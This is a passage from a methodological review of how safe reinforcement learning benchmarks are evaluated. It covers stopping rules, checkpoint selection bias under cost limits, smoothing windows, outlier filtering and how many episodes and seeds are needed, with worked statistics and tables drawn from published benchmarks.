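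Yet this early tolerance reduced violations over all of training. On the racing car task, PPO with the complete ADRC method had a violation rate of 33%, compared with 65% without the target path. Faster tightening also generally led to a higher violation rate, reaching 63% at c = 0.25. A gradual approach can avoid the overshoot that follows a sudden correction, so a method that looks worse early in training may have fewer violations overall.

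Tomilin and colleagues tried a more extreme version on the hardest CRAX tasks. They trained PPO without constraints for the first half of the steps, then switched to a constrained method. This helped on Walker Pathway, where direct training had produced overly cautious policies. On Reacher Reach, every constrained method except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit at the end of training. A longer constrained phase might have changed that result, but they tested only the even split.

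### Rules for ending a run

| Rule | Training ends |
|---|---|
| Fixed budget | After a preset number of environment steps |
| Equal wall-clock time | After a preset number of hours on the same hardware |
| Plateau test | When the curve changes by less than a preset tolerance over some window |
| Patience | After a preset number of evaluations without a new best score |
| Cost below the limit | At the first evaluation with a measured cost of at most d |

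A fixed budget and a time limit don't depend on the results, so a lucky evaluation can't affect when a run ends. Extending training because a favoured method has finished badly removes this protection. The other three rules depend on the results, and each can go wrong when the cost is noisy or oscillates.

Stooke and colleagues' pseudocode continues training "until converged" but gives no test for convergence. A plateau test, the obvious candidate, could pass while the cost is still swinging. In the linear model with costs between 10 and 40, the cost changes by only 2 over the five updates around its lowest point, so a short window could show a plateau there. Over a window of exactly one cycle, the average cost stays at 25 throughout the swings. This also matters when choosing a smoothing window for the reported value.

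How well a patience rule works depends on the score it uses. If the score is reward, the rule could stop ESB-CPO during its unsafe phase, because its reward peaks early and then declines as the constraint tightens. If the score is cost, the rule can end training while the policy is still improving, because later policies fail to beat one measurement that was low by chance.

Stopping training as soon as the measured cost falls below the limit is a form of optional stopping, because a run gets repeated chances to pass the check and needs to pass only once. Suppose a policy's true cost is 28, the limit is 25, and each check has a standard error of 4, as it would with 100 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 40. A single check then passes 23% of the time. If training continues with no real change in the policy, the chance of passing at least one of ten independent checks is 92%.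 The measured cost at a passing check averages 22.7, more than 5 below the true cost. Adding seeds after seeing the results creates the same problem across runs.

Testing the stopped policy on fresh episodes removes this measurement error, but it does not correct the comparison between methods if the cost also oscillates during training. A method whose cost swings between 10 and 40 will soon drop below 25, and tests on fresh episodes will confirm that the policy from that moment is safe. Another method whose cost holds steady at 26 might never stop. The rule can still be reasonable for someone who needs one safe policy and will not train it further. The stopping rule is then part of the method, and a fair comparison would apply it to every method and count runs that never stop as failures.

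For a benchmark, a fixed training budget is the safest default if it covers several cycles of the slowest method. Experimenters can use pilot runs to measure how long a cycle lasts if they then fix the budget and exclude the pilot runs from the results. Publishing the full cost curve of every run lets readers check whether a shorter budget would have changed the ranking.

### Equal steps or equal computing time

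Training each method for the same number of environment steps gives them equal experience but not equal computation. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and SAC on Reacher Reach for 500 million steps each. PPO took 13 minutes, while SAC, which reused each recorded step 16 times on average in their setup, took 41. Under a 13-minute time limit, SAC would complete only about 160 million steps.

Limiting training by time instead of steps could change which method looks better. With equal steps, the Lagrangian version of SAC earned a reward of 4,988 on Humanoid Height, compared with 2,719 for the Lagrangian version of PPO, while PPO's version earned more on Point Goal and Ant Velocity. A time limit would leave the PPO results unchanged but cut SAC's training by about two thirds, if the speed difference were similar on those tasks.

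Other design choices have similar effects. Wagner and colleagues tested their method with and without a critic, a network that predicts future reward and cost. After a small adjustment to one setting, the two versions reached similar trade-offs between reward and safety in the same number of steps. But the version without a critic needed less than a tenth of the computation, so it would have a large advantage under a time limit. A time limit would probably disadvantage the method in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), whose training time on Safety Gym was 28.6 seconds, compared with 10 to 11 seconds for three rivals.

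The fairer budget depends on what is scarce. On a physical robot, each step takes time and risks damage, so equal steps are the better basis. In simulation, steps are easy to collect, and a researcher may care more about the best policy a given amount of computing can produce. But clock time is harder to reproduce because it depends on the hardware and how well the code is optimised. A benchmark can fix the number of steps and report the time per run on named hardware, so that readers can estimate how the methods would compare with equal computing time.

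## Choosing the checkpoint that stands for the run

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and the experimenter has to choose which to report. This choice can determine whether a method meets the cost limit, because the best and last checkpoints can differ as widely as they did in *Learning When to Act*. Part of such a gap can be real, because some checkpoints are better than others. The rest is selection bias, which arises when the experimenter uses the same noisy measurements to pick the checkpoint and to report its performance.

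### The rules in use

| Rule | What the reported number describes |
|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | The policy at the end of the training budget |
| Best on training episodes | The policy with the highest average over recent training episodes |
| Best on evaluation episodes | The policy with the highest score in separate tests |
| Mean of the last few | Typical performance late in training, which no single policy need have |
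| Select, then measure | The policy that won one set of tests, as measured on another set |

The software often determines which checkpoint is reported. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) examined which policy popular libraries return when training ends. Stable-Baselines3 returns the last policy unless the user adds separate evaluations. Sample Factory and RL Games can keep the policy with the best average over recent training episodes. That average combines episodes from several successive policies, all still exploring at random, so it can miss a sudden drop in performance or reflect it late. Two research teams may therefore report different things as "final performance" without either having deliberately chosen what to report.

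### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Suppose a run has K checkpoints with the same true expected reward μ. The experimenter measures each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ and reports the highest result. Its expected value is

E[highest measurement] = μ + c_K × σ, with c_K = ∫ z × K × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. The highest draw equals z when one of the K draws lands on z and the other K − 1 fall below it, which gives the integrand. The constant c_K is 1.16 for 5 checkpoints, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With σ = 4, the best of 20 equally good checkpoints looks about 7.5 points better than it is.

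Averaging over more runs does not remove this error, because the highest measurement in every run has the same upward bias. Using more test episodes per checkpoint reduces the bias by reducing σ. The bias also depends on how often the program saves a checkpoint, which papers seldom treat as important. Testing 100 checkpoints instead of 10 adds almost one σ to the expected result, with no change in the method.

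Real checkpoints differ in quality, so some of the apparent advantage is usually genuine. If their true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the expected advantage of the selected checkpoint over the average one splits into two parts:

real gain = c_K × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

overstatement = c_K × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

When τ and σ are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. Testing all checkpoints on the same episodes reduces the overstatement, because an easy set of layouts raises all the scores together. If the checkpoints' errors have correlation ρ, the bias among equally good checkpoints is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

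### Selection under a cost limit

In safe reinforcement learning, a natural rule is to take the checkpoint with the highest reward among those whose measured cost is within the limit d. This rule favours checkpoints whose cost the experimenter underestimated. Riskier policies often earn more reward, so an unsafe checkpoint that meets the limit by chance will usually beat the safe ones.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 25 and a run has 20 checkpoints. Ten are safe, with a true cost of 22 and a reward of 20. The other ten are unsafe, with a true cost of 30 and a reward of 24. The experimenter tests each on 100 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 40, so each measured cost has a standard error of 4. For simplicity, assume the reward measurements have no error.

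An unsafe checkpoint passes if its measured cost is at least 5 too low, which happens 10.6% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten unsafe checkpoints passes is 1 − 0.894^10, or 67%, so the rule picks an unsafe policy in about two thirds of runs, even though each run also contains ten safe ones. Unsafe policies that pass have an average measured cost of 23.1, so nothing in the results looks wrong.

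| Average over many runs | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the selected checkpoint | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Reward of the selected checkpoint | 22.7 | 22.7 |

The selected policies exceed the limit on average, even though the method appears to stay well below it. The method's reward also looks better than the 20 that a safe checkpoint can earn. Saving twice as many checkpoints of each kind would raise the chance of picking an unsafe one from 67% to 89%.

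The error affects some methods more than others. A Lagrangian method whose cost swings around the limit produces many checkpoints just above it, and any of them may be measured below the limit by luck. A method that stays well below the limit has no such checkpoints, so it gains nothing from the rule.

Testing the selected checkpoint on fresh episodes would reveal the true cost, but the method would then fail even though every run contained safe policies. If the experimenter adds a safety margin by selecting only from checkpoints with a measured cost of at most 20, the chance of picking an unsafe one falls from 67% to 6%. In about 2% of runs no checkpoint qualifies, so the protocol needs a rule for that case, such as taking the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost. More selection episodes would allow a smaller margin.

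### How much the rule changes published results

The robotics benchmark *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect unusually clearly because it reports scores under two rules. It tests a simulated humanoid robot on household tasks. For each run, it compares the best of about 20 checkpoints with the mean of the last five, using 100 episodes per checkpoint and three runs per method. It measures success rates and has no safety constraint, but the arithmetic of selection is the same. ACT and DP imitate human demonstrations, CQN-AS combines demonstrations with trial and error, and DEAS applies reinforcement learning to a fixed set of demonstrations. The table gives averages over nine tasks, except in the last column, which leaves out closing a dishwasher.

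| Method | Best checkpoint | Mean of last five | Gap in points | Gap without the dishwasher task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 74.0% | 67.9% | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| DP | 61.1% | 55.7% | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| CQN-AS | 59.0% | 50.3% | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| DEAS | 54.4% | 40.8% | 13.6 | 6.6 |

Reporting the best checkpoint would have raised DEAS's average more than twice as much as DP's, and cut DP's lead over CQN-AS from 5.4 points to 2.1. The four averages would stay in the same order, but the order on single tasks can change. Zhang and colleagues point out that ACT leads DP at moving a plate on best checkpoints, while DP leads on the mean of the last five. Both differences are under 3 points, and the standard error of DP's last-five score is 4, so this reversal could be due to chance.

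The reversal on the dishwasher task is much larger. At the best checkpoints, DEAS had a success rate of 97.0% and DP had 60.3%, so DEAS led by 37 points. Over the last five checkpoints, DEAS dropped to 27.2% and DP to 50.9%, which put DEAS 24 points behind.

Selection bias cannot explain a drop of 70 points. With 100 independent episodes, the standard error of a success rate is at most 5 points, so the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would look at most about 9 points better than it is. Most of the smaller gaps in the study are within that range, although noise need not be their main cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 70-point drop partly to a real decline late in training. Another possibility is that the policy kept alternating between success and failure. Every episode of this task starts from the same state, so a small change in the policy could affect most of the 100 episodes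 at once. The full series of checkpoint scores could distinguish a steady decline from repeated swings, which the two summary scores cannot do. To distinguish either from selection bias, an experimenter can retest the best checkpoint on new episodes and see whether its score holds.

Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how much reward is lost under each selection rule. They trained PPO 30 times on each of seven simulated control tasks and tested every policy produced during training on 500 episodes. With these accurate scores, they could work out which policy each rule would have picked at any point in training and how good that choice was.

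They first measured degradation, which is how far the latest policy has fallen from the best one so far towards the run's average. Median degradation ranged from 2% on a lunar landing task to 44% on Walker2d, where a two-legged robot learns to walk. They then scored each rule by how much of the gap between the worst and the best policy its choice recovered. For the evaluation rule they used a stricter comparison, the best policy the run could have reached if the time spent on evaluation had gone into further training.

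Dividing each run into an early, a middle and a late phase gave 21 combinations of task and phase. For the median run, the last checkpoint recovered more than 75% of the distance in 20 of these combinations, and the evaluation rule did so in all 21. The evaluation rule gave a better policy than the last checkpoint in 66% of cases with low degradation and 95% of cases with moderate degradation. It also did so in every case with high degradation, but this is nearly true by definition, since high degradation means that the last policy is poor. Choosing the checkpoint with the best average over training episodes beat the last checkpoint in only 44% of cases with low degradation and 61% with moderate degradation.

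The comparison slightly favours the evaluation rule. Echevarrieta and colleagues chose the best-performing of 24 combinations of settings for it, apparently using the same runs as in the comparison, while the rule for training episodes had only six settings to choose from. This selection bias probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

These findings suggest that the last checkpoint is usually an acceptable choice when only reward matters. They don't directly apply to safety, because the experiment included no costs, and a small change in cost can turn a pass into a failure.

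### Selecting on one set of episodes and reporting on another

Experimenters can keep selection bias out of the reported number by choosing the checkpoint with one set of episodes and measuring it with another. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) did this in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* for eight methods on two tasks. In one task a vehicle has to stay in its lane, and in the other a quadrotor flies a loop under a ceiling. An episode is safe only if the system never breaks a constraint. They trained each method with ten seeds per task and used periodic tests of ten episodes to choose one checkpoint per run. They then tested each chosen checkpoint on another 1,000 episodes, so each method's results on a task come from 10,000 episodes.

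A checkpoint may be selected because it was lucky in the first test, but that luck doesn't carry over to the second, so the second result is an unbiased estimate of that policy's performance. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, has long used the same division, with a validation set for selecting the checkpoint and an unseen test set for computing the reported score.

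*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared several validation scores for selecting a checkpoint on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When all checkpoints of a full run were available, selecting by the measure to be reported often worked as well as selecting by a training loss, or better. No score was best in every case, and the ranking of scores changed when the same score also decided when to stop training. For a safety benchmark, this is a modest argument for selecting by reward subject to the cost limit, if the benchmark also ranks methods that way.

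Ten episodes are enough to keep the reported number unbiased, and even one would be, because the second test does not depend on how the experimenter chose the checkpoint. Whether ten are enough to choose well depends on how much the checkpoints differ. The next table applies the earlier formulas to the best of 20 checkpoints, assuming that a single policy's reward has a standard deviation of 40 across episodes. Knowing the checkpoints' true rewards would give a gain of 18.7 if those rewards have a standard deviation of 10, and 5.6 if it is 3.

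| Selection episodes per checkpoint | Real gain if τ = 10 | Real gain if τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 17.3 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 18.5 | 5.2 |

Ten episodes capture over 60% of the possible gain when checkpoints differ widely, but less than a quarter when they are similar.

Ten test episodes will almost always expose a policy that fails half the time, but they often miss rarer violations. One of the rival methods that Yun and colleagues tested, model predictive shielding, switches to a recovery controller when an action looks unsafe. It completed 97.8% of its episodes safely on the lane task. A checkpoint with that safety rate has an 80% chance of getting through ten test episodes without a violation. After ten clean episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true violation rate is 26%. After 1,000, it is 0.3%.

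This weakness may have affected the methods unequally. Yun and colleagues' method corrects unsafe actions with a filter that works regardless of the trained policy, so all of its checkpoints should be safe and selection only has to find one that performs well. Methods without such a filter depend on the selection test to find a safe checkpoint. On the lane task, only 30% of a Lagrangian method's episodes were safe, and at least one of its ten selected policies had no safe episodes. A better selection test might have found safer checkpoints, if the runs contained any. The protocol description also doesn't specify whether checkpoints were selected by reward, safety or a combination, which matters for methods without a filter.

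Some evidence favours short tests. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared the ranking of policies from five episodes with the ranking from 500. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, averaged between 0.84 and 0.98 depending on the task. With 50 episodes it was at least 0.95 on every task. When they limited evaluation time to 20% of learning time, five episodes per test worked best, because longer tests meant testing fewer policies. But these rankings covered entire runs, including early policies that are easy to recognise as bad. Ranking similar policies near the end of training is harder, and so is ranking policies by costs that occur in only a few episodes.

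A compromise is to test in stages. An experimenter could screen 20 checkpoints with ten episodes each, test the best three on another 200 each, and then measure the winner on 1,000 new episodes. Selection would take 800 episodes, compared with 2,000 for testing every checkpoint on 100.

### Whether a method deserves credit for its best checkpoint

Someone who needs a working policy will use the best one available, even if later training made it worse. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) builds this idea into a learning method called TD7, which keeps each policy fixed for several training episodes to measure its performance and at test time uses the best policy observed during training. On this view, a benchmark that reports only the last checkpoint underrates methods that find a good policy and then lose it. If a method's cost swings around the limit, its last checkpoint also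 depends on where in the cycle the training budget ended.

The argument assumes that the user can identify the best checkpoint, but the testing this requires takes time and sometimes causes harm. In Safety Gym, testing 20 checkpoints on 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each takes 2 million steps. That is a fifth of a 10-million-step training run and two fifths of the 5 million steps that As and colleagues used. In BiGym 2.0, finding the best checkpoint can take more steps than training. A typical human demonstration of the quickest task lasts about 170 steps, so 2,000 test episodes of that length would take 340,000 steps, while the online methods trained for 101,000.

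Testing unsafe checkpoints on a physical robot also causes real violations, which a cost rate covering only training episodes leaves out. If a benchmark is meant to represent learning in the real world, it should count the steps spent on selection in the training budget and the resulting costs in the cost rate. TD7 largely meets this requirement because it evaluates policies on training episodes. Echevarrieta and colleagues account for time in their accuracy measure, but they had no costs to count.

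Instability also matters when a system keeps learning after deployment, because its users experience every policy that training produces and cannot freeze the best one. Even when the best policy can be frozen, an unstable method needs more frequent and careful testing than a stable one.

A benchmark that compares training methods should therefore lead with results from a rule that needs no selection, such as the mean of the last five checkpoints, and fix that rule before the first run. Zhang and colleagues chose that mean because it needs no selection. For a safety constraint, the individual costs should appear next to the mean, because costs above and below the limit can cancel out. A second column can report one selected checkpoint per run, measured on fresh episodes. Every method should have the same number of saved checkpoints and selection episodes. The difference between the two columns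 shows how much each method depends on selection. If a proposed method includes selection, the methods it is compared with should be allowed the same selection, or the comparison may reward the selection rule rather than the way the method learns.

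## Setting the smoothing window and the final evaluation

Papers often take a checkpoint's reported cost from the training curve, which usually shows a running mean over the most recent episodes. Several successive policies produced those episodes while still exploring at random. A final evaluation freezes the checkpoint's single policy and runs it on fresh episodes, so the two costs can fall on opposite sides of the cost limit.

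### The windows in use

The OmniSafe library logs the mean cost of the last 100 completed episodes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used this value as the training cost when they tested whether a model that scores camera images could help a Lagrangian method drive more safely. Each epoch had 20,000 steps. An episode on their racing track lasts 1,000 steps, so an epoch adds 20 episodes, and the cost for the "final epoch" averages over the last five versions of the policy. On another task, episodes last 500 steps, so 100 episodes cover half as much training.

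| Reported value | Window | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe training cost, racing track | Last 100 completed episodes | 100,000 steps |
| Reference return and cost in Safety Gym | Last five epochs | 150 episodes for the simpler robots, 300 for the four-legged one |
| Final reward in CRAX's efficiency measure | Last 10% of the curve | 50 million steps |
| A smaller fixed share of training | Last 5% of the curve | 500,000 steps of a 10-million-step run, 25 million of a 500-million-step run |
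| Main results in CRAX | 128 evaluation episodes | The final policy only |

### Lag and hidden swings

A moving average lags by about half its window. If the cost changes at a steady rate, the mean of the last N values equals the value (N − 1)/2 steps earlier. For example, if the cost rises by 4 per epoch, the current policy already has a cost of 33 when the five-epoch mean reaches the limit of 25. The same lag makes an improving policy look worse than it is.

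Averaging also hides the swings that a delayed multiplier can cause. If the cost follows a sine wave with period P, a window of length L shrinks the height of the wave by the factor

|sin(πL/P)| / (πL/P)

The next table applies this to a cost that swings between 15 and 35 every 24 updates.

| Window | Lowest and highest value on the curve |
|---|---|
| None | 15 and 35 |
| 5 updates | 15.7 and 34.3 |
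| 12 updates | 18.6 and 31.4 |
| 24 updates | 25 and 25 |
| 36 updates | 22.9 and 27.1 |

Half of the method's checkpoints exceed the limit of 25, by 6.4 on average, but a window of 24 updates smooths the curve into a flat line exactly at the limit. The violations matter because anyone who uses the method gets one checkpoint, not the mean of a cycle. A window that covers whole cycles is still the best choice for estimating the mean, because the result doesn't depend on where in the cycle training stopped. The costs of individual checkpoints should appear next to that mean.

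Verdicts on single runs can depend heavily on the window. Tetteh and Fleming trained one version of their method ten times on the racing track, in two batches of five. They list each run's cost in the final epoch and its average over the last ten epochs. With a limit of 25, four of the ten runs pass under one rule and fail under the other:

| Run | Final epoch | Last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, seed 123 | 36.4 | 22.4 |
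| First batch, seed 456 | 21.7 | 32.6 |
| Second batch, seed 123 | 28.2 | 21.6 |
| Second batch, seed 789 | 27.0 | 21.5 |

The first batch's average rose only slightly, from 22.4 to 22.5. Four of its five runs passed under either rule, but a different run failed under each.

### Why many points on a curve carry little information

Neighbouring points are correlated, so averaging more of them reduces random error less than averaging independent points would. On the racing track, consecutive values in the OmniSafe log share 80 of their 100 episodes. The average of the last ten values therefore uses 280 episodes rather than 1,000, and gives the middle ones more weight. If the episodes are independent and the policy stays the same, this average is as precise as a plain mean of 238 episodes. Its standard error is 35% smaller than that of a single logged value, compared with 68% smaller for an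 average of ten independent values.

Points that share no episodes can also be correlated, because the policy changes gradually. If neighbouring points have correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further point, then n points are equivalent to about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. CRAX logs a value every million steps, so the last 10% of a run contains 50 points. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to fewer than six independent points.

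The interval between tests affects how smooth a curve looks. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared their method, CAL, with others that follow different training schedules, and they point out that the curves differ in smoothness because the methods were tested at different intervals. If a method is tested less often, a short spike in cost can fall between two tests and be missing from its curve. In the example above, testing every 24 updates would catch the same phase of each cycle and produce a flat line anywhere between 15 and 35. A fair figure shows every method tested after the same number of environment steps and marks each test.

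### Training cost and evaluation cost

Tetteh and Fleming also tested their final policies on the hardest level of the racing track, with 50 episodes per run. The training costs below are averages over the same runs.

| Method | Runs | Training cost | Evaluation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 269.2 | 291.5 |
| CPO | 3 | 36.1 | 50.2 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 3 | 55.8 | 108.6 |
| PPO with a multiplier, different settings | 2 | 20.9 | 10.7 |
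| PPO with PID control | 3 | 22.8 | 23.2 |

The evaluation cost was nearly double the training cost in one row and half of it in another, so no simple correction converts one into the other. The training figure covers several policies that explored at random, while the evaluation ran one policy, without random actions, on different episodes. Chance also affects the results, because a few very high-cost episodes account for much of the average.

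Comparing the two numbers can expose mistakes. One of Tetteh and Fleming's runs trained for 39 epochs but saved only the untrained policy. That policy had an evaluation cost of 308, while the same method's other two runs had 27 and 16. Including the faulty run would have raised the method's average from 22 to 117, but Tetteh and Fleming noticed the error and excluded it.

Papers don't always make clear whether the costs they report come from training or evaluation. In the main text of *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues describe their results as averages over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but in the appendix on settings they write that reported reward and cost come from training episodes. If the appendix's description applies to the main results, those costs include the effects of exploration.

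Claims about the trained policy need a fresh evaluation, while claims about safety during learning need data from the training episodes. Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during learning should cover all of the system's actual experience, not just separate tests. Wu and colleagues report both kinds of data, with curves from extra test episodes and separate box plots of the training costs for each quarter of the run.

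### Deterministic or sampled actions

For a robot with continuous controls, the network usually outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action. During training, the program samples the action from the distribution they define. In an evaluation, the experimenter can keep sampling or always use the mean, which makes the policy deterministic. Tetteh and Fleming's main evaluations use deterministic actions.

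Training with sampled actions controls the cost of the sampling policy. The deterministic version is a different policy, and its cost can be much higher or lower. For example, if a policy samples between a shortcut with a cost of 50 and a detour with a cost of 0, its average cost is somewhere between the two, but the deterministic version always takes the same option and so has a cost of either 50 or 0.

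| Probability of the shortcut | Expected cost with sampling | Cost if it always takes the likelier route |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 22.5 | 0 |
| 55% | 27.5 | 50 |

Removing the randomness can thus turn a small difference between two policies into a very large one. With continuous controls the effect is usually less abrupt, but removing the randomness can still either raise or lower the cost. Random actions can push a robot over the edge of a hazard zone it would otherwise just avoid. They can also free a car that is stuck against a barrier, where a deterministic policy might repeat the same action and incur a cost at every step until the episode ends. This might explain part of the rise from 55.8 to 108.6 in the table above, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect.

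An experimenter who knows how the system will run after training should test it that way. If the benchmark isn't designed for a particular use, the experimenter can report the sampled cost first, since the methods were trained to limit it, and add the deterministic cost in a second column.

### Fixed evaluation episodes

Many simulators accept an evaluation seed, a number that fixes the layout of a test episode. Using the same seeds for every method ensures that no method gets easier layouts than another. The shared layouts may still happen to be unusually easy or hard, which would affect every method's results.

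Tetteh and Fleming tested six methods on two sets of 50 racing episodes, and five had a lower cost on the second set. One variant of their own method had a mean cost of 39.6 on the first set and 22.6 on the second, so it exceeded the cost limit on the first set but met it on the second. Over its three runs, 20 of 150 episodes had a cost above 100 on the first set, compared with 11 of 150 on the second. A difference of nine episodes could be due to chance. Repeatedly adjusting a method on one fixed set also causes selection bias, so the final test needs seeds that weren't used for tuning.

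Setting a seed does not guarantee that it works as expected. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming found three problems:

- The simulator could draw new traffic at every reset, even with the same seed.
- A simulator that ran several episodes in a row carried over some of its state, so the result of one episode depended on the previous ones.
- Seeds 10,000 to 10,049 looked like new scenarios, but the program mapped them back to the first 50 scenarios of the training pool.

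They solved the first two by fixing the traffic and starting a new simulator for each episode. Repeating five episodes then gave identical results. The third remained, so their MetaDrive results don't show how the policies handle unfamiliar roads. A second simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, ignored the requested seed, so they used 200 episodes per run there to reduce the effect of chance.

### Removing outliers

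OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares methods by the distribution of their episodic costs over training, including the most extreme violations. According to its text, PID control markedly reduces the extremes of the plain Lagrangian method. But both figure captions state that data points over three standard deviations were filtered out, which removes the extreme violations the figures are meant to show. The captions don't specify whether the standard deviation was calculated separately for each method.

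The case study is in a separately hosted copy of the documentation. OmniSafe's official benchmark results page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, does not mention a filter. The filter is therefore not confirmed as part of OmniSafe's standard procedure, and it may affect only those two figures.

A simple calculation shows how much such a filter can remove. Suppose an episode has a high cost with probability p and a low cost otherwise, and the two differ by D. The high cost is (1 − p)D above the mean, and the standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)). The filter removes the high costs if

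√((1 − p)/p) > 3, which means p < 0.1

The filter deletes every accident that happens in fewer than one episode in ten, however severe it is. For example, if 95 episodes have a cost of 10 each and five have a cost of 400 each, the mean is 29.5 and the method fails a limit of 25. The cutoff is about 285, so the filter removes all five accidents, and the mean drops to 10 and the violation rate to zero.

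Real costs take more than two values, but the filter can still remove up to a tenth of all episodes, those with the highest costs. It rarely removes low costs because costs can't be negative, so overall it makes methods look safer. It also favours methods with rare, severe accidents over those with frequent ones, because frequent accidents raise the standard deviation and therefore the cutoff.

Very uneven costs occur in practice. On the second level of the Goal task with the simplest robot, the official OmniSafe table gives P3O a mean cost of 65.84 and a standard deviation of 195.76. Nine evaluations with a cost near 0.6 and one with a cost of about 653 would produce almost exactly these figures. This explanation is plausible because, according to the page, another of its tables uses ten evaluations, but other explanations are possible. If it is correct, one more low-cost evaluation would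 have put the bad result beyond three standard deviations, and the filter would have cut the mean from about 60 to 0.6.

Removing a data point is reasonable if the simulator crashed or the log is corrupt. The experimenter should set the removal rule in advance, base it on the fault rather than the size of the cost, and report how many points were removed. If a few extreme values make a figure hard to read, a logarithmic scale keeps them visible. Wu and colleagues plot outliers as separate points in their box plots.

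### How many episodes a final evaluation needs

If a policy breaks the limit in a share p of its episodes, a test with n independent episodes estimates that share with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The approximate 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. With 50 episodes and a measured violation rate of 30%, the margin is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%.

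This formula fails if the test finds no violations, because it then gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean test too unlikely. A policy with violation rate p gets through n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

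| Test episodes | Margin at a measured rate of 30% | Upper bound after no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | 14% |
| 50 | ±13 points | 5.8% |
| 128 | ±8 points | 2.3% |
| 200 | ±6 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% |

To show with 95% confidence that a policy's violation rate is below 1%, an evaluation needs 299 episodes without a violation. To show that it is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Current evaluations often use far fewer episodes. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling electricity systems, uses 10 to 50 evaluation episodes for each of five training seeds. The example script on OmniSafe's official page evaluates each saved policy on a single episode, which is not enough to measure its safety.

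Counting steps instead of episodes does not solve the problem. A robot in a safe part of the arena tends to stay there for a while, so a 1,000-step episode without a violation is not 1,000 independent tests. The bound also applies only to one frozen policy. Pooling episodes from several runs does not give the same guarantee for the training method, because the runs differ.

For the mean cost, the number of episodes matters most when results are close to the limit, as they often are in CRAX. Five of the constrained methods have a total of 60 reported costs on its Goal, Push, Circle and Reach tasks across the three difficulty levels, and 33 of these are between 24 and 26. If episodic costs have a standard deviation of 40, ten runs with 128 episodes each leave a standard error of 1.1 from random variation between episodes alone. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take 160,000 episodes in total.

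On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward of all methods, 37.2, but was disqualified because its cost of 25.1 was over the limit. PPO with a multiplier won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. In a separate experiment with the same settings but only three runs of 300 million steps, FOCOPS had a reward of 36.8 and a cost of 24.8, so it would have won. A benchmark could list results this close to the limit as undecided.

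## Choosing the number of seeds and computing the uncertainty

Only more runs can average out the randomness in training, and each run takes a lot of compute. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at a leading conference in 2022. Of 18 papers that used a common set of simulated robots, 11 reported three to five runs per method and only three reported more than ten.

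Researchers had known for years that this was too few. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times with identical settings on a task in which a simulated animal learns to run. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the average learning curves looked as if they came from different methods. A t-test across all of training gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits will look extreme, but a paper with five runs per method shows only one such group for each.

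Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might report. Published median scores were often far from the expected value. One method, DER, was probably better than another, OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. The median was reliable only with 50 to 100 runs. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that papers should report intervals instead of single numbers.

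### What 20 runs showed in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues also measured safety, which neither of those studies did. CRAX is fast enough that they could train each of eight methods 20 times on the easiest level of all eight tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. They calculated how the 95% confidence interval of the final score narrows as runs are added. The half-width of the interval, averaged over tasks, methods, and both reward and cost, was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three, and 22% with five.

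Most of this early narrowing follows from the standard formula. For K runs with a measured standard deviation s, the half-width is t × s/√K, where the multiplier t accounts for the uncertainty in s. The value of t is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five. The second column of the next table gives the half-width in units of s. The other columns concern a method whose runs sometimes fail.

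| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval | Chance of seeing no failure if 10% of runs fail | Upper 95% bound on the failure share after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 s | 81% | 78% |
| 3 | 2.48 s | 73% | 63% |
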